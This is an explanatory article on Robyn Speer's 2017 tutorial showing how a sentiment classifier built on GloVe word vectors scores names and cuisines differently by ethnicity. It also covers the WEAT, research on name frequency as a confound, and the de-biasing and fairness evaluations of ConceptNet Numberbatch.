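# Robyn Speer's "How to make a racist AI without really trying" and the debate on bias in word embeddings

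## What was Speer's tutorial responding to?

*How to make a racist AI without really trying* is a programming tutorial that Robyn Speer published in July 2017 on the blog of ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge for language software. It shows how to build a small program that rates text as positive or negative, using standard parts that are free to download. But the finished program rates sentences differently when they differ only in a person's name or a type of food, and the differences follow ethnic lines. The tutorial was a response to a problem that Speer had run into while analysing restaurant reviews, and to two recent research papers on prejudice in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in much language software.

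### How words become numbers

To a computer, "superb" and "excellent" are two unrelated strings of letters. Word embeddings, or word vectors, let it compare them by meaning. An algorithm assigns each word a list of numbers, commonly 300 of them, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. To set these numbers, the algorithm uses only a very large body of text, without any definitions.

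One of the two best-known methods is GloVe, from Stanford University. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, start from a table that records how often each word occurs near each other word. Take "ice" and "steam". In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" is about nine times as likely to turn up near "ice" as near "steam", while "gas" is about twelve times as likely to turn up near "steam". For "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, the ratio is close to one. The ratios pick out what separates the two words. To turn this into vectors, the algorithm adjusts them until, for each pair of words i and k, the following equation comes as near to true as possible:

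wᵢ · uₖ + bᵢ + cₖ = log Xᵢₖ

Here Xᵢₖ is the number of times word k occurs near word i. Each word has two vectors, w for the word itself and u for when it appears as a neighbour. The dot product wᵢ · uₖ multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The terms b and c account for how common each word is overall. Because the right-hand side is a logarithm, subtracting one word's vector from another's corresponds to taking a ratio of counts, so differences between vectors also carry meaning.

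The other method, Google's word2vec, moves through the text a few words at a time, adjusting the vectors so that they can be used to predict a word's neighbours from the word, or the word from its neighbours. Pennington and colleagues show that both methods ultimately draw on the same co-occurrence statistics. Neither method can distinguish patterns that reflect a word's meaning from those that reflect what people tend to say about the thing it names.

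Programs usually measure the closeness of two vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, 0 that they stand at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. The words nearest to "frog" in GloVe, as the Stanford NLP Group lists them, include "frogs", "toad" and "litoria", a genus of tree frogs. Arithmetic works as well. Subtract "man" from "king", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen". Speer took the mystery out of this example in April 2017, in *ConceptNet Numberbatch 17.04*, an earlier post on the ConceptNet blog: the sum amounts to a search for a word that people use like "king" but in the company of "she" and "her".

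Few practitioners in 2017 had reason to train word vectors themselves, because good vectors take hundreds of gigabytes of text to train and research groups had already put theirs online. The GloVe file that Speer used is a 1.75-gigabyte download with vectors for 1.9 million words, learned from 42 billion words of web pages. The word2vec file covers 3 million words and phrases from Google News. Google does not release the news text, so outsiders could benefit from it only through the vectors. People also took the famous embeddings out of habit, and Speer remarked that it was not yet typical to compare embeddings before choosing one.

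Speer picked GloVe for the tutorial because its source was comparatively transparent. But Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) concede in *A New Pair of GloVes* that the 2014 release did not carefully document the exact data versions and preprocessing. Someone who downloaded GloVe in 2017 therefore knew roughly where the text came from but had little chance of checking what was in it.

### Opinions from a word list

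Sentiment analysis is the task of rating how positive or negative a text is. Companies use it to follow social media and customer feedback, and some traders use it in automatic stock trading. Perhaps its most common form involves no machine learning. People compile a sentiment lexicon, a list of positive and negative words, and a program counts how many of each a text contains. Compiling such a list takes a lot of judgement. In the lexicon that Speer used, which Hu and Liu published in 2004, "ambitious" is positive and "audacious" is negative. "Refund" is also positive, although customers mostly ask for one when something has gone wrong.

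Counting misses every word that is not on the list. With embeddings, a program can learn what distinguishes the vectors of the listed positive words from those of the negative ones, then rate any other word that has a vector. That includes slang and rare adjectives, but also words that should have no rating, such as first names and nationalities. Speer points out that a plain count can be no more biased than whoever made the list. When a program infers the ratings, they also depend on the text the vectors came from.

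### Speer and the restaurant reviews

Speer built word vectors herself. At Luminoso, a company that makes text-analysis software, she maintained ConceptNet, a graph that links words and phrases by labelled relations (a link of the type "used for" might join "oven" to "baking"). Its contents come from expert-made dictionaries, volunteers and games designed to collect knowledge. Luminoso had represented meaning by vectors from the start, when the idea seemed a bit crazy, as ConceptNet's blog recalls. In *ConceptNet Numberbatch*, Speer, Chin and colleagues combined the graph with word2vec, GloVe and other embeddings. The resulting vectors came first in both parts of a 2017 contest on word similarity across languages. Speer therefore had a rival product to recommend when she criticised word2vec and GloVe. Readers could rerun her comparison because she published the code, but she had a stake in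 the result.

Speer's April post described how she came across the problem. She had built a system that used word embeddings to work out from reviews how much people liked a restaurant, and it ranked Mexican restaurants lower. Neither the star ratings nor the text of the reviews explained the lower ranking. Speer traced it to the word "Mexican" itself. Web pages often discuss "Mexican immigrants" and "illegal immigrants", frequently together, so the two adjectives appear in similar contexts and their vectors end up close. "Illegal" would be a serious criticism in a restaurant review, so the system treated "Mexican" as negative too.

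Speer gave no figures for this episode, and the word "Mexican" may not account for all of it. *Othering and Low Status Framing of Immigrant Cuisines in US Restaurant Reviews*, a later analysis of 2.1 million Yelp reviews, found that reviewers are more likely to describe non-European cuisines as cheap and dirty, even after controlling for price. The wording of the reviews may therefore also have lowered Mexican restaurants' scores, in ways that are hard to notice from reading a few reviews. Isolating the effect of the word "Mexican" requires holding the rest of the sentence fixed, as the tutorial does.

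### Gender in the Google News vectors

The first of the two papers, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), applied the king-and-queen arithmetic to gender and occupations. Its title is an analogy produced by the Google News vectors, which also produce "father is to doctor as mother is to nurse". To find out how common such answers were, the researchers had a program search for pairs of words that fit the pattern "she is to x as he is to y". It scored each pair by the cosine between the differences she − he and x − y, and discarded pairs whose words were too far apart for a sensible comparison. Ten American crowd-workers then judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least five of the ten saw a gender stereotype in 29 pairs, including sewing and carpentry, nurse and surgeon, and housewife and shopkeeper. At least five rated 72 pairs as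 appropriate, such as queen and king.

Analogies are vivid examples of bias, but the standard method for solving them exaggerates it by excluding the starting word from the possible answers. For "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the method cannot return "doctor", even if that is the closest word. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention this rule in an appendix, and they also have evidence that does not depend on it. They measured where occupations fall along the line between "she" and "he", and found homemaker, nurse and receptionist at the "she" end and maestro, skipper and protege at the "he" end. These positions correlated with crowd-workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was (a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The positions in word2vec also correlated with those in GloVe, at 0.81, so the pattern was not limited to one news corpus or one algorithm.

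Simple word counts could easily have missed this gender bias. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention a nurse's sex mainly when they think it unusual. The vector for "nurse" is still closer to "female" than to "male", because it reflects all the contexts in which the word appears.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that a single direction in the vector space captures most of the difference between pairs such as "she" and "he". They could then subtract this direction, and Speer later adapted their technique for doing so. They mentioned race only briefly, noting that along a line from "minorities" to "whites", the occupations closest to "whites" included parliamentarian and lawyer, while those closest to "minorities" included butler and footballer. They left measuring and removing such biases to future work.

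### The name test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan covered race more fully in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. A draft had been public since August 2016, and *Science* published the article in April 2017, three months before the tutorial.

Their method imitates the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which psychologists use to detect associations that people may not report or even know they have. Subjects pair flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, and then the other way round. They respond faster to the first arrangement, and the difference in response times measures the association. In the original 1998 study by Greenwald and colleagues, subjects also found it easier to pair pleasant words with typically European-American names than with typically African-American ones.

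Vectors have no response times, so Caliskan and colleagues used cosine similarity instead. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) takes two equally large sets of target words, X and Y, here the two groups of names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, here pleasant and unpleasant words. The association of a single word w is its average similarity to the pleasant words minus its average similarity to the unpleasant ones:

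s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

The effect size d is the gap between the two groups of names, divided by the spread of scores across all the names together:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y combined

A d of zero means the groups do not differ on average, and d cannot exceed 2 when the groups are of equal size. To test whether the gap could be due to chance, the WEAT redivides the names into two equal groups in every possible way and calculates how often the gap is larger than the original.

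With 32 names in each group, 25 pleasant words such as "sunrise" and 25 unpleasant ones such as "filth", Caliskan and colleagues obtained d = 1.41 from GloVe. The probability of so large a gap by chance was below one in 100 million. They ran the same procedure on other pairs of groups, and on word2vec:

| Comparison | People (IAT), d | GloVe, d | word2vec, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant or unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
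| European-American and African-American names, pleasant or unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| The same, with names from a hiring experiment | none | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| Male and female names, career or family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Young and old people's names, pleasant or unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

In the hiring experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the names. Applicants with European-American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer. The same names differ in pleasantness in GloVe, which fits the idea that implicit associations influence employers but cannot show that they do.

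Caliskan and colleagues warn against reading across the rows to conclude that GloVe is more prejudiced than people, because the human figures reflect variation among people and the WEAT figures reflect variation among words. The drop from 1.41 to 0.58 also shows how much the result depends on the vectors. The researchers attribute the noisier word2vec results to a smaller corpus in which many of the names are rare. Even for GloVe, they had to drop some African-American names for rarity, along with an equal number of randomly chosen European-American names.

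The rarity of the names turned out to matter more than was known in 2017. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) applied the test to social media posts from different American metropolitan areas. The scores tracked local measures of racial animus, but only through the frequency of the names. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution with the WEAT in general, citing a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that it systematically overestimates bias. The direction of the name result is better supported than its size. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) replaced the short lists of pleasant and unpleasant words with larger ones from an established psychological dictionary, and European-American names again came out as more pleasant.

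Speer wrote in April 2017 that nobody had seemed to be talking about ethnic bias in word vectors until the *Science* article appeared. She used the article's two lists of names in her tutorial but did not adopt the view of its co-author Arvind Narayanan, who had argued in Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases* that designers should leave the vectors alone and handle prejudice in a separate component.

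Neither paper contained a working program whose output changed with a person's ethnicity. Bolukbasi and colleagues described a hypothetical search engine that would rank John's page above Mary's for a computer science query. Caliskan and colleagues observed that Google Translate turned a gender-neutral Turkish pronoun into "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse. Speer set out to show, in a few dozen lines of code, how distances between word vectors could make a program treat names differently by ethnicity.

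## How does an ordinary sentiment classifier come to score names by ethnicity?

Speer built the classifier to be as ordinary as possible, taking the easiest option at each step. She used a design that Iyyer and colleagues describe, in a 2015 paper on deep averaging networks, as a well-known way to use word vectors. The ConceptNet tutorial includes all the code and much of the output, so a reader can follow how a name gets its score.

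### From a word list to a sentence score

The program loads the GloVe vectors, each a list of 300 numbers. It then looks up a vector for each word in Hu and Liu's lexicon and drops the words that have none, particularly misspellings such as "fancinating". About 6,600 words remain, each labeled positive or negative. The program sets aside a random tenth of them for testing and trains the classifier on the rest.

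The method is logistic regression, and the result of the learning is a single formula:

score(x) = m · x + k

Here x is a word's vector, m is a list of 300 weights and k is a constant. The score is the natural logarithm of the odds that the word is positive, so 0 means even odds and 3 means odds of about 20 to 1. Training goes through the words 100 times and adjusts the weights so that the positive words score higher and the negative ones lower.

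The formula labels 95.02% of the test words correctly, which implies 33 errors in 663 words. The individual scores also mostly look sensible. "Low-cost" gets 9.24, "totalitarian" gets −10.85, and even the misspelled "disapointment" gets −8.74. But the test words come from the same lexicon as the training words, and people chose the words in that lexicon because they express an opinion. The accuracy figure therefore doesn't measure how well the formula scores words that express no opinion.

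To score a sentence, the program splits it into words and averages their scores. Speer lists several things this ignores, including phrases and negations such as "not happy", and very common words count as much as any others. It still ranks simple opinions in the right order: "this example is pretty cool" gets 3.89, "this example is okay" gets 2.80 and "meh, this example sucks" gets −1.18. Speer then tried sentences that express no opinion:

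| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |

The classifier gives a sentiment score to any word vector. It was trained only on words that express an opinion, and it has no output that means "this word expresses no opinion". Its weights reflect whichever features of the vectors separated the listed positive words from the negative ones. Names and nationalities also have those features to different degrees, because their vectors come from the same web pages. When two sentences differ in one word, the gap between their scores depends only on where those two words lie in the vector space.

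A name's position in an embedding reflects much social information. In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) ran a clustering algorithm on the word2vec, GloVe and fastText vectors of American first names. They gave it no information about the people who bear the names, yet the clusters followed race, age and gender. They then looked for the words most closely associated with each cluster. To rule out chance, they compared these associations with those from 10,000 random rotations, which preserve the distances between names but scramble their alignment with other words. One cluster of names in GloVe was associated with "cartel", "undocumented" and "culpable".

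An obvious fix is to train the classifier on neutral words too. Speer tried this with 800 neutral words and a strong weight on predicting "neutral", and reports that the results were not much different, though she gives no figures. One possible reason is that 800 words cover very little of a 300-dimensional space, so the classifier learns what is neutral only near those words, and the names may be far from them.

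### How large is the gap between two names?

Averaging makes the differences look smaller than they are. "My name is Emily" and "My name is Shaniqua" have four words each and share three of them, so the gap between the two names is four times the gap between the sentences:

4 × (2.229 − (−0.470)) ≈ 10.8

Since the scores are logarithms, a gap of 10.8 means that the odds of a word belonging on the positive list rather than the negative one differ by a factor of about 49,000. The gap is about as wide as the one between "easygoing" (8.75) and "demonizes" (−2.10) in the test words. The factor does not measure a degree of dislike, and there is no right answer as to which list a first name belongs on.

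The same calculation works for the food sentences, which have six words each because the program splits "Let's" at the apostrophe. If all six have vectors, the scores for "Italian" and "Mexican" differ by about 9.9, almost as much as those for "Emily" and "Shaniqua."

Names on the same list can also have very different scores. Emily and Heather, both on Speer's "White" list, differ by 3.3, about twice the 1.7 between Heather and Yvette, who is on the "Black" list. Yvette and Shaniqua, both on the "Black" list, differ by 5.8. The four scores fall in the order that racial bias would predict, but these are only four names, which Speer chose as illustrations.

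### The test on four groups of names

Speer therefore scored 160 names: 50 from the "White" list, 50 from the "Black" list, 30 Hispanic and 30 labeled "Arab/Muslim". The first two lists come from the *Science* article, the Hispanic names from statistics on common names in the United States, and the "Arab/Muslim" names from baby-name websites. Speer acknowledges that this last list conflates religion with ethnicity.

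GloVe has vectors for 153 of the 160 names. Speer shows every 25th row of the resulting table. Judging by the positions of those rows, six of the seven missing names are on the "Black" and "Arab/Muslim" lists and one is on the "White" list. So GloVe already covers some lists better than others.

The test splits the variation in scores into two parts, the variation between the averages of the four groups and the variation of names around their own group's average. The between-group share, R-squared, is 0.208. The F-value compares the two parts after dividing each by its degrees of freedom, which are 3 for four groups and 149 for 153 names in four groups:

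F = (0.208 / 3) / (0.792 / 149) ≈ 13.04

If the groups did not really differ, an F-value this high would occur about once in 7.6 million tries (p = 1.31 × 10⁻⁷), so differences this large are very unlikely to be an accident of which names were on the lists.

A name's group accounts for about a fifth of the variation in scores, though, and the rest lies within the groups. Among the few individual scores in the tutorial, Megan gets 2.16 and Hank 0.39, although both are "White" names. The highest, 3.92, belongs to Alya, from the "Arab/Muslim" list, which also includes Mohammed, at 0.83. The list a name is on therefore predicts its score poorly, but a system that used these scores would still treat the groups differently on average.

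Speer takes the F-value as her overall measure of ethnic bias and later uses it to compare other word vectors. One weakness is that it doesn't show which names the classifier favours, so a classifier that favoured "Black" names just as strongly would get the same value. The finding that "White" names generally score higher comes from Speer's charts and examples. Another weakness is that the F-value depends on the number of names. With the same R-squared and half as many names, it would be about 6.4.

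Some of the variation within each group may come from the names' other meanings. Speer looks the names up in lower case, so "frank", "chip" and "crystal" from the "White" list share their vectors with ordinary words, as do "ebony" and "jasmine" from the "Black" list. Speer kept these names, but Swinger and colleagues removed such names before their analysis because the vector for "May", for instance, mostly reflects the month and the verb.

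### Do the scores reveal prejudice in the text?

Names may score low because people write about their bearers with hostility, or because some names are rare. The second explanation comes from work on the WEAT, but it also applies to the tutorial because the two methods are closely related. Both measure how far a name lies along a line from negative words to positive ones. The WEAT uses 50 words to define this line, and the classifier uses about 6,000.

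Van Loon and colleagues make the case with 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained a word2vec model on a million tweets sampled evenly across the areas. For each area they then continued the training on 500,000 local tweets and ran the WEAT on the result, using the names and the pleasant and unpleasant words from the *Science* article. They repeated the process five times and averaged the scores. Finally, they compared each area's score with five local measures related to race. The table gives standardised coefficients, first without controls and then with three different sets of controls:

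| Controls | Implicit bias (IAT) | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Standard controls | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Black share of population | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Relative frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

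The standard controls are poverty, population, population density, education, rural households and region. Every coefficient in the first two rows is statistically significant, and none in the last row is. Three of the five also have the wrong sign from the first row. Areas with more racial resentment had *less* anti-Black bias according to the WEAT. This is hard to explain if the WEAT reflected local prejudice, but makes more sense if it reflected how rarely Black names appeared, which depends heavily on how many Black people live in an area.

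Van Loon and colleagues conclude that name frequency explains all five relationships. Their evidence is weaker for segregation, where the coefficient is −0.12 with the standard controls and still −0.12 with the frequency control. More importantly, the regressions explain why scores differ between areas, but they don't show how much of the average gap between Black and white names would remain if all the names were equally common. The vectors also differed from the tutorial's because they were trained with word2vec on a small body of tweets. Van Loon and colleagues left GloVe to future work.

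### How rarity could make a name negative

The proposed explanation is that word embeddings tend to place rare words near each other, and negative words tend to be rarer than positive ones. Rare names would then end up closer to negative words, regardless of what anyone wrote about people with those names.

The first step has strong support, including for GloVe. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings* (2023), Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues randomly shuffled all the words of the English Wikipedia. This kept each word's frequency but removed its real associations with other words. Vectors trained on the shuffled text still made frequent words look male, and GloVe made rare words look female, probably because "he" occurs 11.8 million times in the original text and "she" only 3.5 million times.

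Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias Metrics*, then tested whether word frequency distorts measures of ethnic bias. They measured whether some 4,600 words were closer to "african" or to "european", and randomly deleted or duplicated sentences containing "european" to change how common it was. The scores shifted, although the contexts in which "european" appeared stayed the same on average. The distortion was strongest in GloVe, where frequent words moved towards the more frequent of the two terms and rare words towards the rarer one. Speer's classifier may be more exposed to such effects than the WEAT, which uses cosine similarity and so ignores the length of a word's vector. Speer's formula does depend on length, which earlier research reviewed in the paper found to vary with word frequency.

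Evidence on the second step is mixed. *Positive words carry less information than negative words* (2011) examined English, German and Spanish words that people had rated for emotion and found that positive words are used considerably more than negative ones. But *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (Dodds and colleagues, 2014), which van Loon and colleagues cite for this step, covers 100,000 words in ten languages and reports that the lean towards positive words is "strongly independent of frequency of word usage". If common and rare words are equally positive, rarity alone should not make a name look negative. Speer does not report whether the negative words in Hu and Liu's lexicon are rarer on the web than the positive ones, which is what matters for the tutorial.

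The evidence on names is similarly uneven. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, counted how often 3,757 American first names occur in the text used to train several language models. In C4, a large collection of web pages, the median white woman's name occurs 41,710 times and the median Black woman's name 16,843 times. For men the figures are 163,014 and 125,743. In BERT, a Google model from 2018, the more common non-white names also tended to score as more pleasant, with a rank correlation of 0.49 when pleasantness was measured against 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. With a shorter list of eight of each, the correlation vanished (−0.02). In three other models it was weak or absent on both lists.

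Two studies suggest that a name's frequency and its association with race can each affect how newer systems treat it. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had five small open models choose which of two names better fitted a sentence, and estimated the effects of popularity and race jointly. Popular names had an advantage in all five models. Names typical of white Americans had an advantage in three and a slight disadvantage in the other two. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, looked at the vocabularies that language models use to divide text into units. After controlling for frequency and length, they found that the odds of a name being a single unit in at least one vocabulary were 0.42 times as high for names associated with Black Americans as for white-associated names. A model can therefore receive one name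 whole and a comparable name in several pieces.

Properties of a vector space other than frequency can also distort these measures. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) rescaled the vectors of seven models, including GloVe and word2vec, so that they vary equally in all directions. More than 30% of 70 WEAT results then gained or lost statistical significance. Some effects shrank and others grew, so the usual scores can understate or exaggerate an association.

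### What frequency leaves unexplained

Rarity may well account for part of the gap between names in the tutorial. The "Black" list includes names such as Lashelle, Teretha and Percell, which must be rare on web pages, while most names on the "White" list are common. Speer's regression has group as its only predictor, so it cannot separate the effect of rarity from that of ethnicity. But rarity is unlikely to account for the whole gap. Emily and Heather are both common, and their scores still differ by 3.3. Swinger and colleagues also found a group of names near "cartel" and "undocumented", and a tendency of rare words to cluster together would not by itself explain such specific associations.

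Speer's explanation for the food sentences, that "Mexican" shares contexts with "illegal" in writing about immigration, fits much better than word frequency. The writers need not be prejudiced, because a neutral news report about immigration law would also bring the two words together. Frequency is a poor explanation because "Italian", "Chinese" and "Mexican" are all everyday words with many thousands of occurrences, so their vectors reflect a wide range of contexts. "Chinese" also scores lower than "Italian", though it is hardly rarer.

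The cause makes little difference to a person whose name a product scores. If a company answers customer messages in order of sentiment, most negative first or last, the gap between Emily and Shaniqua in a message of 100 words is only about 0.11, enough to change the order only when two messages are nearly tied. In a message of four words the gap is 2.7, more than the difference between "this example is okay" and Heather's introduction. If rarity is the cause, white customers with unusual names would be affected too, but Black customers would still be affected more often because their names are rarer in the training text. The cause does matter to whoever repairs the system, since removing the association between a group and negative words could leave the effect of rarity in place.

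## Does changing the word vectors remove the bias, and at what cost?

In the last part of the ConceptNet tutorial, Speer repeated the procedure with other vectors. She kept the lexicon, the type of classifier and the lists of names, and replaced GloVe first with word2vec and then with her own Numberbatch:

| Vectors | Accuracy on opinion words | F-value for names | Probability of such an F-value by chance |
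|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 95.02% | 13.04 | 1.31 × 10⁻⁷ |
| word2vec | 94.30% | 15.57 | 7.43 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Numberbatch 17.04b | 97.46% | 3.81 | 0.0118 |

Word2vec has a higher F-value than GloVe, even though it learned from news articles rather than the open web. Numberbatch's F-value is less than a third of GloVe's. If Numberbatch covers about as many of the names as GloVe does, a name's group accounts for about 7% of the variation in its scores, compared with 21% for GloVe. The difference between groups is still larger than chance would usually produce. Speer said that the problem was smaller but not solved. She added that she might have found settings that made it look solved, but that using them would have been a bad move.

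Unlike GloVe, Numberbatch draws on the ConceptNet graph and several sets of vectors, and it has gone through a de-biasing step. The tutorial introduces both changes at once, so its figures cannot show how much each contributes.

### How the graph moves the vectors

Speer, Chin and Havasi (2017), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, describe how they combine the graph with existing vectors. The main technique is retrofitting, which Faruqui and colleagues introduced in 2015. It looks for new vectors that make the following sum as small as possible:

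Ψ = Σᵢ [ αᵢ ‖qᵢ − q̂ᵢ‖² + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖² ]

Here q̂ᵢ is the original vector of word i and qᵢ is its new vector. The inner sum runs over the words j that ConceptNet links to word i. The first term grows as a word moves away from its original position, and the second grows as it moves away from its neighbours in the graph. The total is smallest when each word is at a weighted average of its old vector and its neighbours' new ones. The weights βᵢⱼ come from the strength of the links. If a word has no original vector, αᵢ is zero, so its position depends only on its neighbours.

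Retrofitting tends to pull all word vectors towards those of heavily connected words such as "person". Speer and colleagues therefore subtract the average vector from every word's vector and rescale each to length 1. They do this separately for word2vec and GloVe, then join the two sets and compress them to 300 numbers per word.

This process could narrow the gaps between names without any de-biasing. For example, if the graph links both "Emily" and "Shaniqua" to "given name", retrofitting pulls both towards the same point, regardless of what people write online about people with those names. It could also add prejudice, because volunteers wrote part of the graph. In a later release, Speer filtered out some harmful statements that the ConceptNet project blamed on "disruptive or confused" contributors.

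### Subtracting an unwanted distinction

The de-biasing step adapts the gender subtraction of Bolukbasi and colleagues, who looked for the direction g that best captures the differences between the vectors in ten pairs such as "she" and "he". If g has length 1, the following formula removes it from a word's vector w:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

The dot product w · g measures how far the word lies along the gender direction. Subtracting that amount leaves w′ · g = 0, so the word no longer leans towards either end. *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (2019) extends the method to race and religion, which have more than two groups. Each set of defining words has one word per group, such as "church", "mosque" and "synagogue", and the unwanted directions come from the differences between these words and their average.

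Applying the formula to every word would remove all information about gender from the vectors, including the difference between "aunt" and "uncle". Someone has to decide which words should keep the distinction. Bolukbasi and colleagues had asked crowd-workers to judge this, and Speer used their answers to train a classifier that sorts the vocabulary, so that "mother" and "father" keep their gender but "homemaker" and "programmer" lose it. She reported that this reduced the measured gender bias to almost nothing on word pairs she had not used to find the gender direction.

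No such judgements existed for ethnicity and religion. Speer set a narrower goal there: to remove the correlation between words for groups of people and words that express positive or negative sentiment. "Mexican" can stay close to "Mexico", but should be no closer to insults than "Italian" is.

To check the result, she wrote *bias.py*, a program that runs whenever Luminoso rebuilds the vectors. One of its tests compares 15 broad ethnic terms with 16 stereotype words, including "criminal", "lazy", "elegant" and "genius". For each stereotype word s, it finds the group term g with the strongest association and subtracts the average over all the group terms:

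bias(s) = max cos(g, s) − mean cos(g, s)

The final score is the average over the stereotype words. Before computing the cosines, the program centres each set of vectors by subtracting its mean. The list of stereotype words excludes those used in the de-biasing step, so the check does more than confirm that the step's subtraction worked. But the score cannot reach zero in practice, because even random differences between group terms put one of them slightly closer to a stereotype word than the others. The score also counts a group's strong association with "genius" as heavily as one with "criminal".

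Another test in the same program uses 120 first names, nearly all of which also appear in the tutorial. Speer had therefore been monitoring Numberbatch on almost the same names before she published its F-value. The F-value is less independent than it looks, although the tutorial measures something different because it trains a new classifier.

### Is there no trade-off?

Under the heading "There is no trade-off", Speer concluded from the rise in accuracy that "you can have data that's better because it's less racist." Readers objected that Numberbatch differs from GloVe in much more than de-biasing. Numberbatch might have been at least as accurate without the de-biasing step.

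Some also doubted that the gain was statistically significant. It probably is, but only barely. On a test of the same size, Numberbatch would make about 17 errors, compared with GloVe's 33. If the two test sets were independent samples, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 50.

The objection about the cause is much stronger. Speer and colleagues had already tested Numberbatch 16.09, which they built in September 2016, seven months before the first release with de-biasing. It beat word2vec and GloVe on all four of their tests of word relatedness, which compare a program's ratings of word pairs with people's. It also scored 56.1% on a set of SAT analogy questions, against 48.6% for word2vec. The graph had therefore improved the vectors before any de-biasing. The graph may well help with sentiment in particular, because it links synonyms, and a test word is easy to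 classify when its synonyms are in the training list.

Speer made a more direct comparison in her April 2017 post, where she reported that de-biasing lowered Numberbatch's results on word-similarity tests by about 1%, much less than the margin of error. She described this small trade-off as a loss of accuracy "for a good cause", three months before she denied that there was a trade-off.

Her claim is sound advice for a developer, since replacing GloVe or word2vec with Numberbatch in this classifier improved accuracy and reduced the differences between names. But these figures do not show that the vectors were better *because* they were less racist. The accuracy test used opinion words, so treating names equally could not raise a program's score. Her restaurant example, where the low score for "Mexican" was an error, supports the causal claim better, but she gave no figures for it.

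### Independent rankings

Two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology soon turned nearly the same set-up into a general measure. Sweeney and Najafian, in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings* (2019), also trained a logistic regression on Hu and Liu's lexicon. But they applied it to identity terms, such as nationalities and religions, instead of names. For each of t identity terms k, the classifier gives a probability f(k) that the word is negative. They divide each probability by the total, so that the shares add up to 1, and measure how far the shares are from equal:

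Pᵢ = f(kᵢ) / [f(k₁) + … + f(kₜ)]

RNSB = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(t Pᵢ)

This is the Relative Negative Sentiment Bias. It is zero when all the terms have the same probability of being negative. To give a sense of scale, two terms with probabilities of 90% and 10% would produce an RNSB of 0.37 with natural logarithms, and two terms with shares of 57% and 43% would produce 0.01. Sweeney and Najafian obtained these scores:

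| Identity terms | GloVe | word2vec | Numberbatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| National origin | 0.6225 | 0.1945 | 0.0102 |
| Religion | 0.3692 | 0.1026 | 0.0291 |

Numberbatch does far better than the others on both rows. GloVe does worst, whereas word2vec had the highest F-value in Speer's test on names. A set of vectors can evidently do relatively badly on names and relatively well on nationalities, so neither test can replace the other.

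The size of Numberbatch's lead may be misleading. The RNSB depends only on shares, so two terms with probabilities of 9% and 1% also score 0.37, although a program would label both positive. The measure is also sensitive to how extreme a classifier's scores are. Numberbatch's vectors are rescaled to length 1, and short vectors tend to produce milder scores when the training penalises large weights, as it does here. That could lower the RNSB even if the order of the nationalities stayed the same. Multiplying all the scores by the same factor would not change the F-value.

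The RNSB also measures nearly the same thing Speer set out to remove, the link between identity terms and sentiment words. A good result is evidence that the de-biasing step worked, but it is weaker evidence about biases that Speer did not target. Sweeney and Najafian attribute Numberbatch's fairness to its "mixture of curated corpora" rather than to the de-biasing. Their experiment can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because they did not test a version without de-biasing.

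Numberbatch's lead is less decisive on other measures. Schlender and Spanakis (2020), in *Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness*, compared how the 2019 release of Numberbatch, GloVe and word2vec represent Christianity, Islam and Judaism. Numberbatch had the least bias on the RNSB, which they averaged over 20 runs because it varies with the random choice of training words. It also did best on MAC, the average cosine distance between religious terms and stereotype words. But it was the most biased of the three on the WEAT, scoring 0.767 against 0.676 for GloVe and 0.395 for word2vec. Its MAC result may be partly due to the subtraction of the average vector, which tends to bring cosines closer to zero for all words, including those unrelated to religion.

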